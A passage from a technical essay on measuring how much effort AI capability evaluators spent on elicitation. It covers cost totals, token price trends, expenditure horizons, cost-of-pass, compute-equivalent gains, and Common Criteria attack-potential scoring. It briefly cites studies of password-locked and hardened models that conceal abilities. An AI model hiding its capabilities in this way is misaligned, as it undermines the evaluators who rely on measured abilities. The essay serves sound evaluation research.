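| Cost of tokens | $2,000 | $32,000 |
| Total | $38,000 | $36,800 |

The totals differ by about 3%, but the teams did very different work. Team A spent seven or eight person-weeks reading transcripts and revising its setup. Team B spent one person-week on its setup and then ran the model on 16 times as many tokens as Team A. Team A is more likely to miss an ability that shows only in long runs or after many attempts. Team B is more likely to miss one that is hidden by a fault in the scaffold. A reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell which kind of ability was more likely to have been missed.

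### What evaluators have paid

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 attempts at tasks, with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for about $40,000 in compute, or less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the leaderboard's cost at about $46,000 for 242 "agent runs", or about $190 each. The second average is so much higher because each run covers a whole benchmark rather than a single task.

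Both figures leave out staff time. Before the leaderboard's software existed, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. At $120 an hour, that is $4,800, roughly ten times the average bill for running a model on the leaderboard's most expensive benchmark, Online Mind2Web. The bill for a single model can also be far above the average. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000.

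Other published cost figures omit other terms of the formula. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports more than 470,000 runs and over $120,000 in model fees at list prices, but the dollar figure excludes more than 28,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Those hours would add about $70,000 at $2.50 per H100-hour, the rate that Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses in its own estimates. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, gives no price for runs of open models on the testers' own machines, but states that these were "not zero-cost runs".

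The cost of the reported runs can also leave out most of the development effort. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models forecast research outcomes, such as which papers will be cited most. The listed model fees for the reported runs total about $4,815, while developing the benchmark cost $11,364. The larger figure presumably includes the smaller, in which case the reported runs accounted for about 42% of the spending.

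Some of the money spent on an evaluation does not go toward elicitation. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. By Hugging Face's figures, one evaluation costs about $8,000 for the agent's work and $1,320 for grading by the small model o3-mini. Grading by the larger o1 would cost about $16,600, raising the total from $9,320 to $24,600 with no change in what the agent did. Repeats that only make an average more precise also add cost without adding elicitation. Eight repeats of everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would raise its cost to about $320,000.

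Even money spent on the model's own attempts is a poor measure of how well the team searched. Hugging Face reports that a $22,000 comparison of agent setups, run with the testing software Exgentic, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes the spread to the scaffolds, but model prices may explain part of it, because *General Agent Evaluation*, the study that introduced Exgentic, used more than one model. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 451 of 555 tasks for $106.95 and GPT-5.6 Luna completed 448 for $4.77. This 22-fold difference in cost does not imply that the testers put 22 times as much effort into Sol.

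### How a total ages

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall in the cost of AI at 13-fold a year. If both teams could get the same results from their models for a thirteenth of the cost a year later, Team B's total would drop from $36,800 to about $7,300, but Team A's would drop only from $38,000 to about $36,200. Two efforts that cost nearly the same in one year would differ about fivefold in cost the next.

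The 13-fold figure refers to the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, not the price of a token. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 per question. Buyers get savings like this largely by switching to newer models.

Prices per token have changed far less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked 21,024 posted prices and found that a given model's price fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The effect on the two teams depends on which rate applies.

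| What the team buys again a year later | Fall in cost | Team A's total | Team B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark result | 13-fold | $36,200 | $7,300 |
| The same number of tokens from an equally capable model | 40% | $37,200 | $24,000 |
| The same number of tokens from the same model | 7% | $37,900 | $34,600 |

The last row is usually the right one for the model under test, because an evaluator who wants to know what a particular model can do can't switch to a cheaper one. The evaluator can replace the agents that write prompts and read transcripts, so their costs could fall much faster. An attacker who only wants the result can also switch models, which makes the first row more relevant to misuse.

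None of these rates is firm enough to use as a standard correction. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. For any given level of performance, costs fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the capability-adjusted fall in token prices at 71% a year, well outside Zhu's interval. It also found that prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year because two popular models had started at promotional prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that the best available performance keeps requiring higher spending, so testing the newest models may not get cheaper at all.

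A dollar total needs a date and a price list because token prices change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses the prices of 24 September 2025 and makes them easy to replace. By then, OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, so o3 tokens that cost $10,000 at launch would cost $2,000 on that list.

### Setting the score against the spending

An evaluator can report both the spending and the score it bought. A METR review of capability metrics treats an agent's score as a function of spending, *s*_A(*x*), and a human's score on the same task as *s*_H(*x*). Evaluators usually fix the spending and report the score, which works if the score soon levels off as spending rises. They can also fix a score and report the spending needed to reach it, but some models can't reach that score at any level of spending.

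In July 2026, METR introduced a metric that uses both curves. The expenditure horizon is the largest sum at which the agent still does at least as well as a human given the same money:

expenditure horizon = sup { *x* ≥ 0 : *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*) }

where "sup" means the upper end of the set. Suppose an agent and an engineer each try to make a program run faster.

| Spending on each | Agent's speed-up | Engineer's speed-up |
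|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 2% |
| $1,000 | 20% | 12% |
| $5,000 | 25% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 27% | 35% |

The expenditure horizon is $5,000. According to the review, most tasks today follow this pattern, with agents ahead on small budgets and people ahead on large ones. If the agent is ahead at every level of spending, there is no finite horizon.

The horizon is also unstable where the curves have similar slopes. If each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to the agent's score and 12 to the engineer's, the gap between them changes by only 2 points each time. A one-point change in the agent's score, whether from error or better elicitation, would then move the horizon by a factor of about three.

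METR's review says that spending should ideally include every cost, such as the cost of running experiments, and not only the agent's tokens or the human's time. Development effort is awkward to include because the horizon then depends on how many tasks the team expects a setup to serve, which has nothing to do with how good the setup is. If a team spent $38,000 on a setup and charged all of it to the program above, the agent could not start on a $5,000 budget. If the team spread the same cost over 1,000 similar tasks, it would add $38 to each.

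Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a simpler measure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer to a problem:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

An attempt that costs $3 and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $15, because it takes five attempts on average to get a success. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and, in practice, that someone can tell when an answer is right.

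If a model never succeeds, as in reports that it lacks an ability, its estimated cost-of-pass is infinite, whether it failed 10 times or 10,000. But the failures still give a lower limit. After *n* failures in *n* independent attempts, the success rate is at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so the cost-of-pass is at least about a third of what the team spent on the attempts. A team that paid $3 each for 500 failed attempts, or $1,500 in all, could report that a success would cost at least about $500 on average. This is more useful than reporting only the total spent, though it holds only for the setup the team tried.

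Cost-of-pass is a poor guide for choosing elicitation techniques when the aim is to find a model's upper limit. Erol and colleagues tried voting among three or four answers on six test sets, and it never lowered the best cost-of-pass. Someone buying correct answers would therefore be right to skip voting, but an evaluator looking for a dangerous ability also has to consider techniques that raise the score at a high cost per correct answer, because an attacker may be willing to pay it.

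### Whether unlike inputs add up

A dollar total would measure effort, not just spending, if staff time and computation could replace each other at the same rate on every task, and if all teams paid the same prices and were equally skilled.

Staff time and computation can replace each other to some extent, as automatic prompt optimisers show. But Team B could not have spent all of its $36,800 on tokens, because nobody would then have chosen the tasks or checked what the agents were doing. The choice of technique is a stricter limit on what spending can achieve. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompts could not recover the hardened models' programming ability, so a team that spent ten times as much on prompting would have had about the same chance of recovering it.

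A bigger problem is the exchange rate between labor and tokens. At $120 an hour and $4 per million tokens, the formula equates an hour of work with 30 million tokens, whether the task is virology or programming. But the value of extra tokens varies greatly by task. Ye and colleagues compared models that answered directly with agents that could search a set of files and often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. With the agents, accuracy rose from near zero to about two thirds on questions about professors' research, rose by about 10 points on citation forecasts, and hardly changed on predictions of paper awards. The exchange rate also changes as prices change. If the same inference cost a thirteenth as much, an hour of work would equal 390 million of today's tokens, even though an hour spent reading transcripts would be no more useful than before.

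Economists have worked out when equal spending means equal output. Erol and colleagues build on a 1957 paper by Michael Farrell, which calls a producer technically efficient if it can't cut any input without losing output, and price efficient if it uses the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. Two teams with the same spending, prices and methods would be equally likely to find an ability if both were efficient in both senses. But an evaluator can't know the cheapest mix for finding an ability that may not exist.

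Teams also pay different prices for the same models. OpenAI gave the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team credits for using its models. Zhu notes that discounts for cached input, batch processing and large customers can push real prices below the posted ones, and that one model had three different prices at its release. A developer testing its own model pays only what its servers cost to run. If that were a quarter of the list price, the developer could accurately report a cost of $12,800 for Team B's work, while a team with free credits would report $4,800 and a team paying list price would report $36,800. This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because teams can report their quantities and price them from the same public list, with a standard hourly rate for staff.

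Unlike hours, labor cost accounts for differences in skill if an elicitor who is twice as good earns twice as much. But pay would have to vary a great deal for this to work. In Palisade's first hacking competition, one entrant spent about 500 hours and another about 17, and they got the same score. At $120 an hour, their labor would cost $60,000 and $2,040, and the second entrant would have needed to earn about $3,500 an hour to make the costs equal. Labor cost would also leave out the existing scaffolds that the second entrant built on. A standard hourly rate is worse still, because it removes whatever adjustment for skill the real wages contained.

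Better accounting could satisfy the condition about prices, but not the other three. A dollar total is still useful for planning an evaluation, or for judging whether an attacker could afford to repeat it. But as a measure of how hard a team tried, it hides the information a reader most needs. Computer security certifiers also add unlike inputs, but they use points from a fixed table instead of prices, so their totals at least don't change with the market.

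### Comparing teams without a total

A more cautious rule is to say that one team's effort exceeded another's only if the team used more of every resource. Under this rule, Teams A and B can't be ranked, because A used more hours and B used more tokens. A third team with 320 hours and 9 billion tokens would rank above both, whatever the wages and token prices. The rule doesn't require converting hours and tokens into a common unit, but it still assumes that the teams were about equally good at using them.

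The rule also leaves many pairs unranked, and more as the list of inputs grows. If each input were equally likely to be larger for either team, independently of the others, one team would have the larger value for both of two inputs half the time, but for all five terms of the cost formula only 6% of the time. Real inputs tend to rise together because bigger projects spend more on most things, so the true share of pairs that can be ranked is probably higher.

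When the rule can't rank two efforts, it helps to calculate the exchange rate at which they would be equal. Team A spent 260 more hours and Team B used 7.5 billion more tokens, so their efforts are equal if an hour is worth about 29 million tokens. Their prices imply a rate of 30 million, which is why their bills nearly match. Someone who knows the tasks can then apply a different rate. If most failures came from a confusing tool, an hour spent reading transcripts could easily be worth more than 29 million tokens, which would make Team A's effort greater. If the tasks had an automatic checker and the model succeeded once in a few hundred attempts, an hour would be worth less than that, and Team B's effort would be greater.

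## Training-compute equivalents

Compute-equivalent gain measures the improvement a team achieved, rather than the hours, tokens or dollars it used. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced the measure to compare techniques tested on different benchmarks, where a five-point gain on one may mean much more than the same gain on another. The paper uses training compute as the common scale because models trained with more of it generally score higher.

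To find the gain, an evaluator takes a model trained with compute *C* and measures its score with an enhancement, such as a better prompt or a new tool. The evaluator then estimates *C′*, the training compute that would give the same score without the enhancement.

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

The definition assumes that developers split compute optimally between model size and training data, so *C* and *C′* are the least compute that could produce each score.

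Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A model scores 40, and a new scaffold raises its score to 47. Without the scaffold, those 7 points would take 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much training compute, so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is about 5.

Evaluators rarely have the whole curve. If the only other model in the family used 3 times as much compute and scores 45 without the scaffold, the smaller model with the scaffold beats it, so the gain is more than 3 by an unknown amount. Most of Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower bounds of this kind, because they took scores from published papers instead of running their own experiments. When a paper gave scores at three or more scales, they could fit a curve and read *C′* from it.

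A lower bound partly depends on which models exist. The paper gives "more than 26" both for putting worked examples in the prompt and for having a second model pick the best of 100 answers. The figures match because both come from comparing a GPT-3 model of 6 or 7 billion parameters with the 175-billion version, which took about 26 times as much compute to train.

### Gains and costs in 2023

The table gives the paper's main results by type of enhancement. They come from models that are now obsolete.

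| Type | Examples | Gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, web browser, text retrieval | More than 13 to more than 43 | 0.01–3.3% | 1–1.1 |
| Prompting | Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 to more than 26 | None | 5–50 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches over possible actions | More than 10 | None | About 80 |
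| Choosing among answers | A model that rates candidate answers | About 6 to more than 26 | 0.001–0.45% | 1–200 |
| Fine-tuning data | Cleaned scientific papers, human demonstrations | About 5 to more than 3,900 | 0.04–10% | 1 |

These figures are closer to best cases than to averages. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the largest gain they found on each benchmark, and they note that inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well. AISI's elicitation protocol describes improvements "comparable to increasing training compute between five and twenty times". Those numbers probably come from the Davidson paper, and if so, AISI has presented two lower bounds as the ends of a range.

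### Why a gain does not measure effort

Suppose two teams each spend 80 hours on the model that scores 40. One finds and fixes a bug in the scaffold that garbles the results of tool calls, which raises the score to 54, equivalent to a 25-fold increase in training compute. The other rewords the prompt and gets 42, equivalent to a 1.6-fold increase. The two gains differ 16-fold for the same hours of work.

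Skill can produce the same difference. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini improved somewhat with scaffolds it had built for itself, but reached high scores only with scaffolds built by stronger models.

A gain of 1 is especially hard to interpret. The model may already have been at its limit, or the team may have chosen the wrong technique or stopped too early. A large gain can be just as misleading because it may only reflect a poor starting setup, as in OpenAI's repair of the ARC-AGI-3 testing program. A report of a gain therefore has to describe the setup the team started from.

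The measure also fails for the results that most need an effort statement. If a model solves no tasks before or after elicitation, evaluators cannot calculate *C′*, because models trained with far more or far less compute might also score zero. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a year of elicitation work from a morning of it in these cases.

### Gain per unit of cost

Dividing the gain by its cost gives a return on effort. If an enhancement has a gain of *g* and its one-time compute is a fraction *q* of the original training, then it replaces (*g* − 1) × *C* of extra training at a cost of *q* × *C*:

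return = (*g* − 1) / *q*

If an enhancement improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and uses 1% of the original training compute, each unit of compute spent on it is equivalent to 400 units of extra training compute.

This return is a poor measure when most of the effort is human. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations gives a gain of about 10 for 2.5% of training compute, a return of 360. They estimate that training a grader to check each step of a mathematical solution gives a gain of about 8 for 0.001%, a return of 700,000. But people had to label 800,000 steps to train that grader. Even at five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work, which the paper's figures leave out. Prompting needs no one-time compute, so its return would be infinite however long someone spent on the prompt.

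A team can track its gain against hours worked to estimate whether more elicitation would help. Suppose the gain is 5 after 20 hours, 7 after 40 and 7.4 after 60. The first 20 hours multiplied the model's training-compute equivalent by 5, the next 20 by 1.4 and the last 20 by only 1.06, so more of the same work would probably add little. The team should use held-out scores, because picking the best of 20 equally good prompts can add about 6 points by luck, which would count as a gain of 4 on the curve above.

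### Dependence on the benchmark and the models

A gain applies to one benchmark. Toolformer, a 2023 model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions, but about 1 on translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

The gain also depends on how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a seven-point improvement is a gain of 5. If it adds 20 points, the gain is 2.2, and if it adds only 2, the gain is more than 3,000. A huge gain may therefore mean that extra training compute hardly raises scores on that test. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to results on MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers had a gain of 1,700, and adding voting raised it to 1.2 million. On GSM8K, an easier mathematics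 test, the same methods had gains of 5 and 6. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the fitted figures implausibly high.

The formula gives meaningless results if scores fall as models grow. On one set of algebra questions, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion. The fitted gain from step-by-step reasoning was 0.05, although the technique raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

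The measured gain can also depend on the model family. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of about 9 or more on several tests with Google's PaLM models. With a set of Anthropic models, Davidson and colleagues got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven other tests. They say the results differed because the new tests involved less mathematics and because Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so the extra compute improved performance less than it should have.

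Scaffolds are even harder to measure this way, because a bare language model cannot run programs or browse the web and so provides no baseline. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds instead. An evaluator would then need to run several models from one family in the simpler scaffold and know how much compute was used to train each. Developers of closed models seldom publish that information.

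Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, shows how much guesswork these estimates can involve. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a test of PhD-level science. Across several models and tests, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10 times. Epoch AI had to guess which older model o3 was built on and assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. It could not estimate gains for Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because it lacked either compute figures or enough data points.

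### Whether gains change with scale

Reporting a single number also implies that an enhancement is equivalent to the same multiple of training compute for small and large models. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points without a scaffold and 12 with it. A model trained with 10^5 units of compute scores 50 without the scaffold and 60 with it. Reaching 60 without it would take 10^6 units, so the scaffold is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. For a model trained with 10^7 units, the same calculation gives an increase of about 25-fold.

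The definition then becomes ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues note that one could also measure how far a developer could cut training compute and keep the old score by adding the enhancement. The two measures agree if gains do not change with scale. In this example they differ, because a developer could keep the score of 50 with 6.8 times less compute, not 10 times less.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function of compute. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements had roughly constant gains, but the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, the type behind today's language models, grew with accuracy. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level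 of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the early Transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument plausible but objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach and colleagues studied training methods and say that scaffolding might also depend on scale, but they did not test it. Studies of elicitation techniques point in different directions:

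- *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tested 28 models on proposing scientific ideas, with and without tools. The weakest quarter lost 0.18 points on average when they got tools, and the strongest quarter gained 0.76.
- *RoadmapBench* (2026), a software benchmark, found the reverse. Switching scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by 0.9 points, while weaker models moved by 3 to 10.
- *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding hand-designed structure to a plain coding agent often lowered the scores of capable models. It suggests that their developers' post-training had already taught them what the structure was meant to supply.

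These studies report results in points, and the same number of points represents a different gain on different parts of a curve. Even so, they give enough reason not to assume that a gain measured on last year's model will hold for this year's. A tool may be useless to a model too weak to operate it, and a planning routine may hinder one that already plans well.

### Separating better methods from more inference

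Many enhancements make the model write more, so part of their gain comes from run effort. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small prompt change that raised an agent's average score on ARC-AGI-3 in all four setups but also increased token use. The paper leaves open whether scaffolding helps by making better use of information, by adding inference, or both.

An evaluator who knew the exchange rate between training and inference compute could estimate how much of a scaffold's gain comes from its design and how much from the extra tokens it uses. Suppose a scaffold improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, and uses ten times as many tokens. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a mathematics benchmark on which taking ten times as many samples helped as much as using five times the training compute. At that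 rate, the extra tokens account for a factor of 5 and the design for the remaining factor of 2. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simpler model in which doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute. At that rate, the extra tokens account for the whole gain and the design adds nothing.

Inference compute probably doesn't convert to training compute at a fixed rate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy and the method for choosing answers is good. In that model, the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses another simplified model, in which the benefit of extra attempts depends on the amount of prior training.

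It is safer to measure directly how much of a gain comes from extra tokens, by giving the old setup as many tokens as the new one and comparing their scores. Epoch AI did something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which runs with or without extended thinking. On a logarithmic scale, about half of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained with extended thinking off, and the other half came with 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

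### Model generations and months of progress

Some reports compare an elicitation gain with the improvement from one model to the next. For example, METR (2024) likened the effect of GPT-4's post-training to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and half-jokingly called the unit "GPTs". The size of this unit depends on how much elicitation each model got. METR noted that it had tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher with equal attention. The true step between the models would then be smaller, and the same elicitation gain would equal more "GPTs".

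A model generation is also not a fixed multiple of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into post-training. Comparing an elicitation gain to a generation can still be informative for a particular benchmark and date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, on a set of software tasks, the newest model in a basic scaffold had historically scored below the previous generation's model in the best available scaffold. Better scaffolding had therefore improved performance on those tasks by more than a new generation did, though AISI's latest results showed the gap closing.

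Months of progress are easier to picture. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then

months = 12 × log(*g*) / log(*r*)

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that come to roughly 3 or 4. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for a much higher figure. A gain of 5 is worth about 18 months if *r* is 3, 8 months if it is 10 and 5 months if it is 60. These rates exclude the growth of training runs, for which Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 4.1-fold a year. Including that growth would cut the figure for an *r* of 10 from 8 months to 5.

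Converting scores directly into months avoids estimating compute, but the amount of progress a month represents changes over time. A figure in months therefore needs the rate and date beside it. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, so a 5-point improvement was worth seven and a half months at the old pace and four at the new one. Revising an estimate of the rate also changes the conversion. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. A scaffold that doubled that length would have been worth 8 months under the first estimate and 4.7 under the second.

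### Forecasting future gains

Anyone who releases a model's weights has to consider how much later enhancements will improve the model. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to forecast this improvement in compute-equivalent gain. They started from Davidson and colleagues' figures, added more techniques and adjusted each gain to an imagined "average task". They counted only enhancements that cost at most 10% as much as training and raised inference costs at most 100-fold, limits they call very arbitrary.

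To combine the five types of enhancement, they sorted the gains from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

total gain = *g*₀ × *g*₁^0.6 × *g*₂^0.36 × *g*₃^0.216 × *g*₄^0.13

The exponents are powers of 0.6, their guess at how well different types of improvement combine. By late 2023, the gains were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000. Using 0.5 instead of 0.6 would give about 11,000, and using 0.7 would give about 270,000, roughly 25 times as much. Multiplying the five gains without the exponents would give more than 800 million.

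Experiments could replace guesses about how much the gains from different enhancements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several training improvements in small models, they measured a 7.9x gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7x. Prompts, tools and fine-tuning may overlap to a different degree, but a similar experiment could measure each enhancement alone and then all of them together on the same models.

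Lifland and colleagues' trend line rose by a factor of 10 a year. A week after their forecast, METR reported that about a year of scaffold work had added 8 points to GPT-4's score, while moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 had added roughly 26. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 2. The forecast covers more kinds of enhancement than METR tried, and METR's 8-point gain could have been due to chance, but a factor of 2 is much smaller than a factor of 10. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient and that better forecasts would need experiments.

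## Attack-potential ratings and work factors from computer security

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. As in AI evaluation, a tester's failure to break into a product means little unless readers know what the tester tried. Evaluators therefore rate a product by its attack potential, which is the effort an attacker would need to defeat it. They express this effort in points that cover time, skill, information, access and equipment.

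### The points table

The points come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from looking for a weakness to completing the attack | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise in this type of product and attack | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
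| Knowledge of the target, meaning information about this particular product | Public 0; restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) 3; sensitive (known to certain teams at the developer) 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy (under a day and under 10 copies) 1; moderate (under a month and under 100 copies) 4; difficult (anything more) 10 |
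| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Evaluators add up the five scores for each successful attack, and can choose a value between two levels in borderline cases. Each total falls into one of five bands, and the successful attack with the lowest total determines the product's rating.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Attackers the product resists |
|---|---|---|
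| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated levels |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Up to Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Up to Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Up to High |

Suppose testers find only one attack that works on a hypothetical password-storage device. The attack takes a total of six weeks (7 points) and requires one expert (6). Public information is enough (0), the attacker needs the device itself for less than a day (1), and the equipment is specialised (4). The total is 18, so the attack requires Moderate potential and the device resists attackers up to Enhanced-Basic. If the manufacturer had claimed resistance to Moderate attackers, the device would fail.

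### Scoring discovery apart from repetition

Smart-card laboratories use a different table because, according to the French laboratory CESTI LETI, the state of the art in smart-card attacks changes extremely quickly and powerful attacks are not always costly. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), evaluators score each attack in two parts. "Identification" is the work of discovering the attack and showing that it succeeds. "Exploitation" is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product, assuming that a different person does this with full instructions from the discoverer.

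The password device would score as follows, leaving aside an extra factor for special test samples:

| Factor | Discovery | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Copies needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

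Evaluators add the two totals to get 22. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, a smart card needs 16 points to resist Basic attackers, 21 for Enhanced-Basic and 25 for Moderate. The device therefore gets the same rating as before, although the two tables will sometimes give different ratings.

Discovery corresponds to development effort, and repetition corresponds roughly to run effort. Evaluators add the points for repetition only once, so an attack repeated on a thousand cards scores the same as one repeated on a single card, whereas the run effort of an AI evaluation grows with every attempt.

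The smart-card rules also cover inherited effort. A laboratory may have a procedure from an earlier evaluation that makes an attack quick for its own staff, but it has to rate the difficulty for people outside the laboratory, which is close to the effort of recreating the procedure. Once the certification bodies decide that a new type of attack is mature, the work of inventing it no longer adds points to the rating.

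### Work factors

Cryptographers measure the effort of an attack in operations. A system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^*n* operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, a computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish the attack.

The Common Criteria methodology includes a much smaller calculation, for a system whose users choose pass numbers of four to six different digits. In the worst case, everyone chooses four. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, or 5,026 (about 12 bits) after removing the 14 that count straight up or down. Someone guessing would need 2,513 tries on average, which would take about 42 hours at the system's limit of 60 tries an hour.

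Such a figure is valid only if nobody knows a faster method. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, is usually rated at only about 112 bits of security, because factoring a large number takes far fewer steps than trying every key. Cryptographers can give such ratings because they have defined the problem exactly and spent decades looking for shortcuts.

Elicitors have no known best method and no complete list of things to try. If the password of a password-locked model had 40 random bits, guessing it would take about 550 billion tries on average. But Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good demonstration to recover most of the hidden performance. Rating the ability by the number of possible passwords would have enormously overestimated the effort needed to elicit it.

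Another approach measures how much work people actually do. Around 2000, Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood studied "adversary work factor" in red-team experiments for DARPA, the US military's research agency. They aimed to judge a system's protection by the effort a red team had to put into attacking it. *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of course slides from Sandia, a US national laboratory, similarly describes attack-based metrics in terms of the capabilities and commitment a successful attack requires.

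If the same red team needs 40 hours to defeat one system and 100 hours to defeat another, the second is probably better protected, at least against that team. This comparison doesn't require knowing the best possible attack. But if the team gives up on the second system after 100 hours, we know only that its work factor is more than 100 hours. With several teams, the median can still be known even if some give up. If one team succeeds after 30 hours, another succeeds after 80 and a third gives up at 100, the average is unknown but the median is 80. When every team fails, as in most reports that a model lacks an ability, we know only when each team stopped.

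### Scoring a fictional elicitation effort

Suppose an outside team wants to know whether a model can move a company's old databases to a new system without losing records. After five weeks, it finds a setup in which the model succeeds. The general Common Criteria table could score the work like this:

| Factor | Equivalent in elicitation | Fictional evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Calendar time until the setup works | Five weeks | 7 |
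| Expertise | Skill with models and with the subject | An engineer who applies known techniques well (proficient) | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Unpublished information about the model | The developer's notes on tool use, under a non-disclosure agreement (restricted) | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Length of access to the model | Three weeks (moderate) | 4 |
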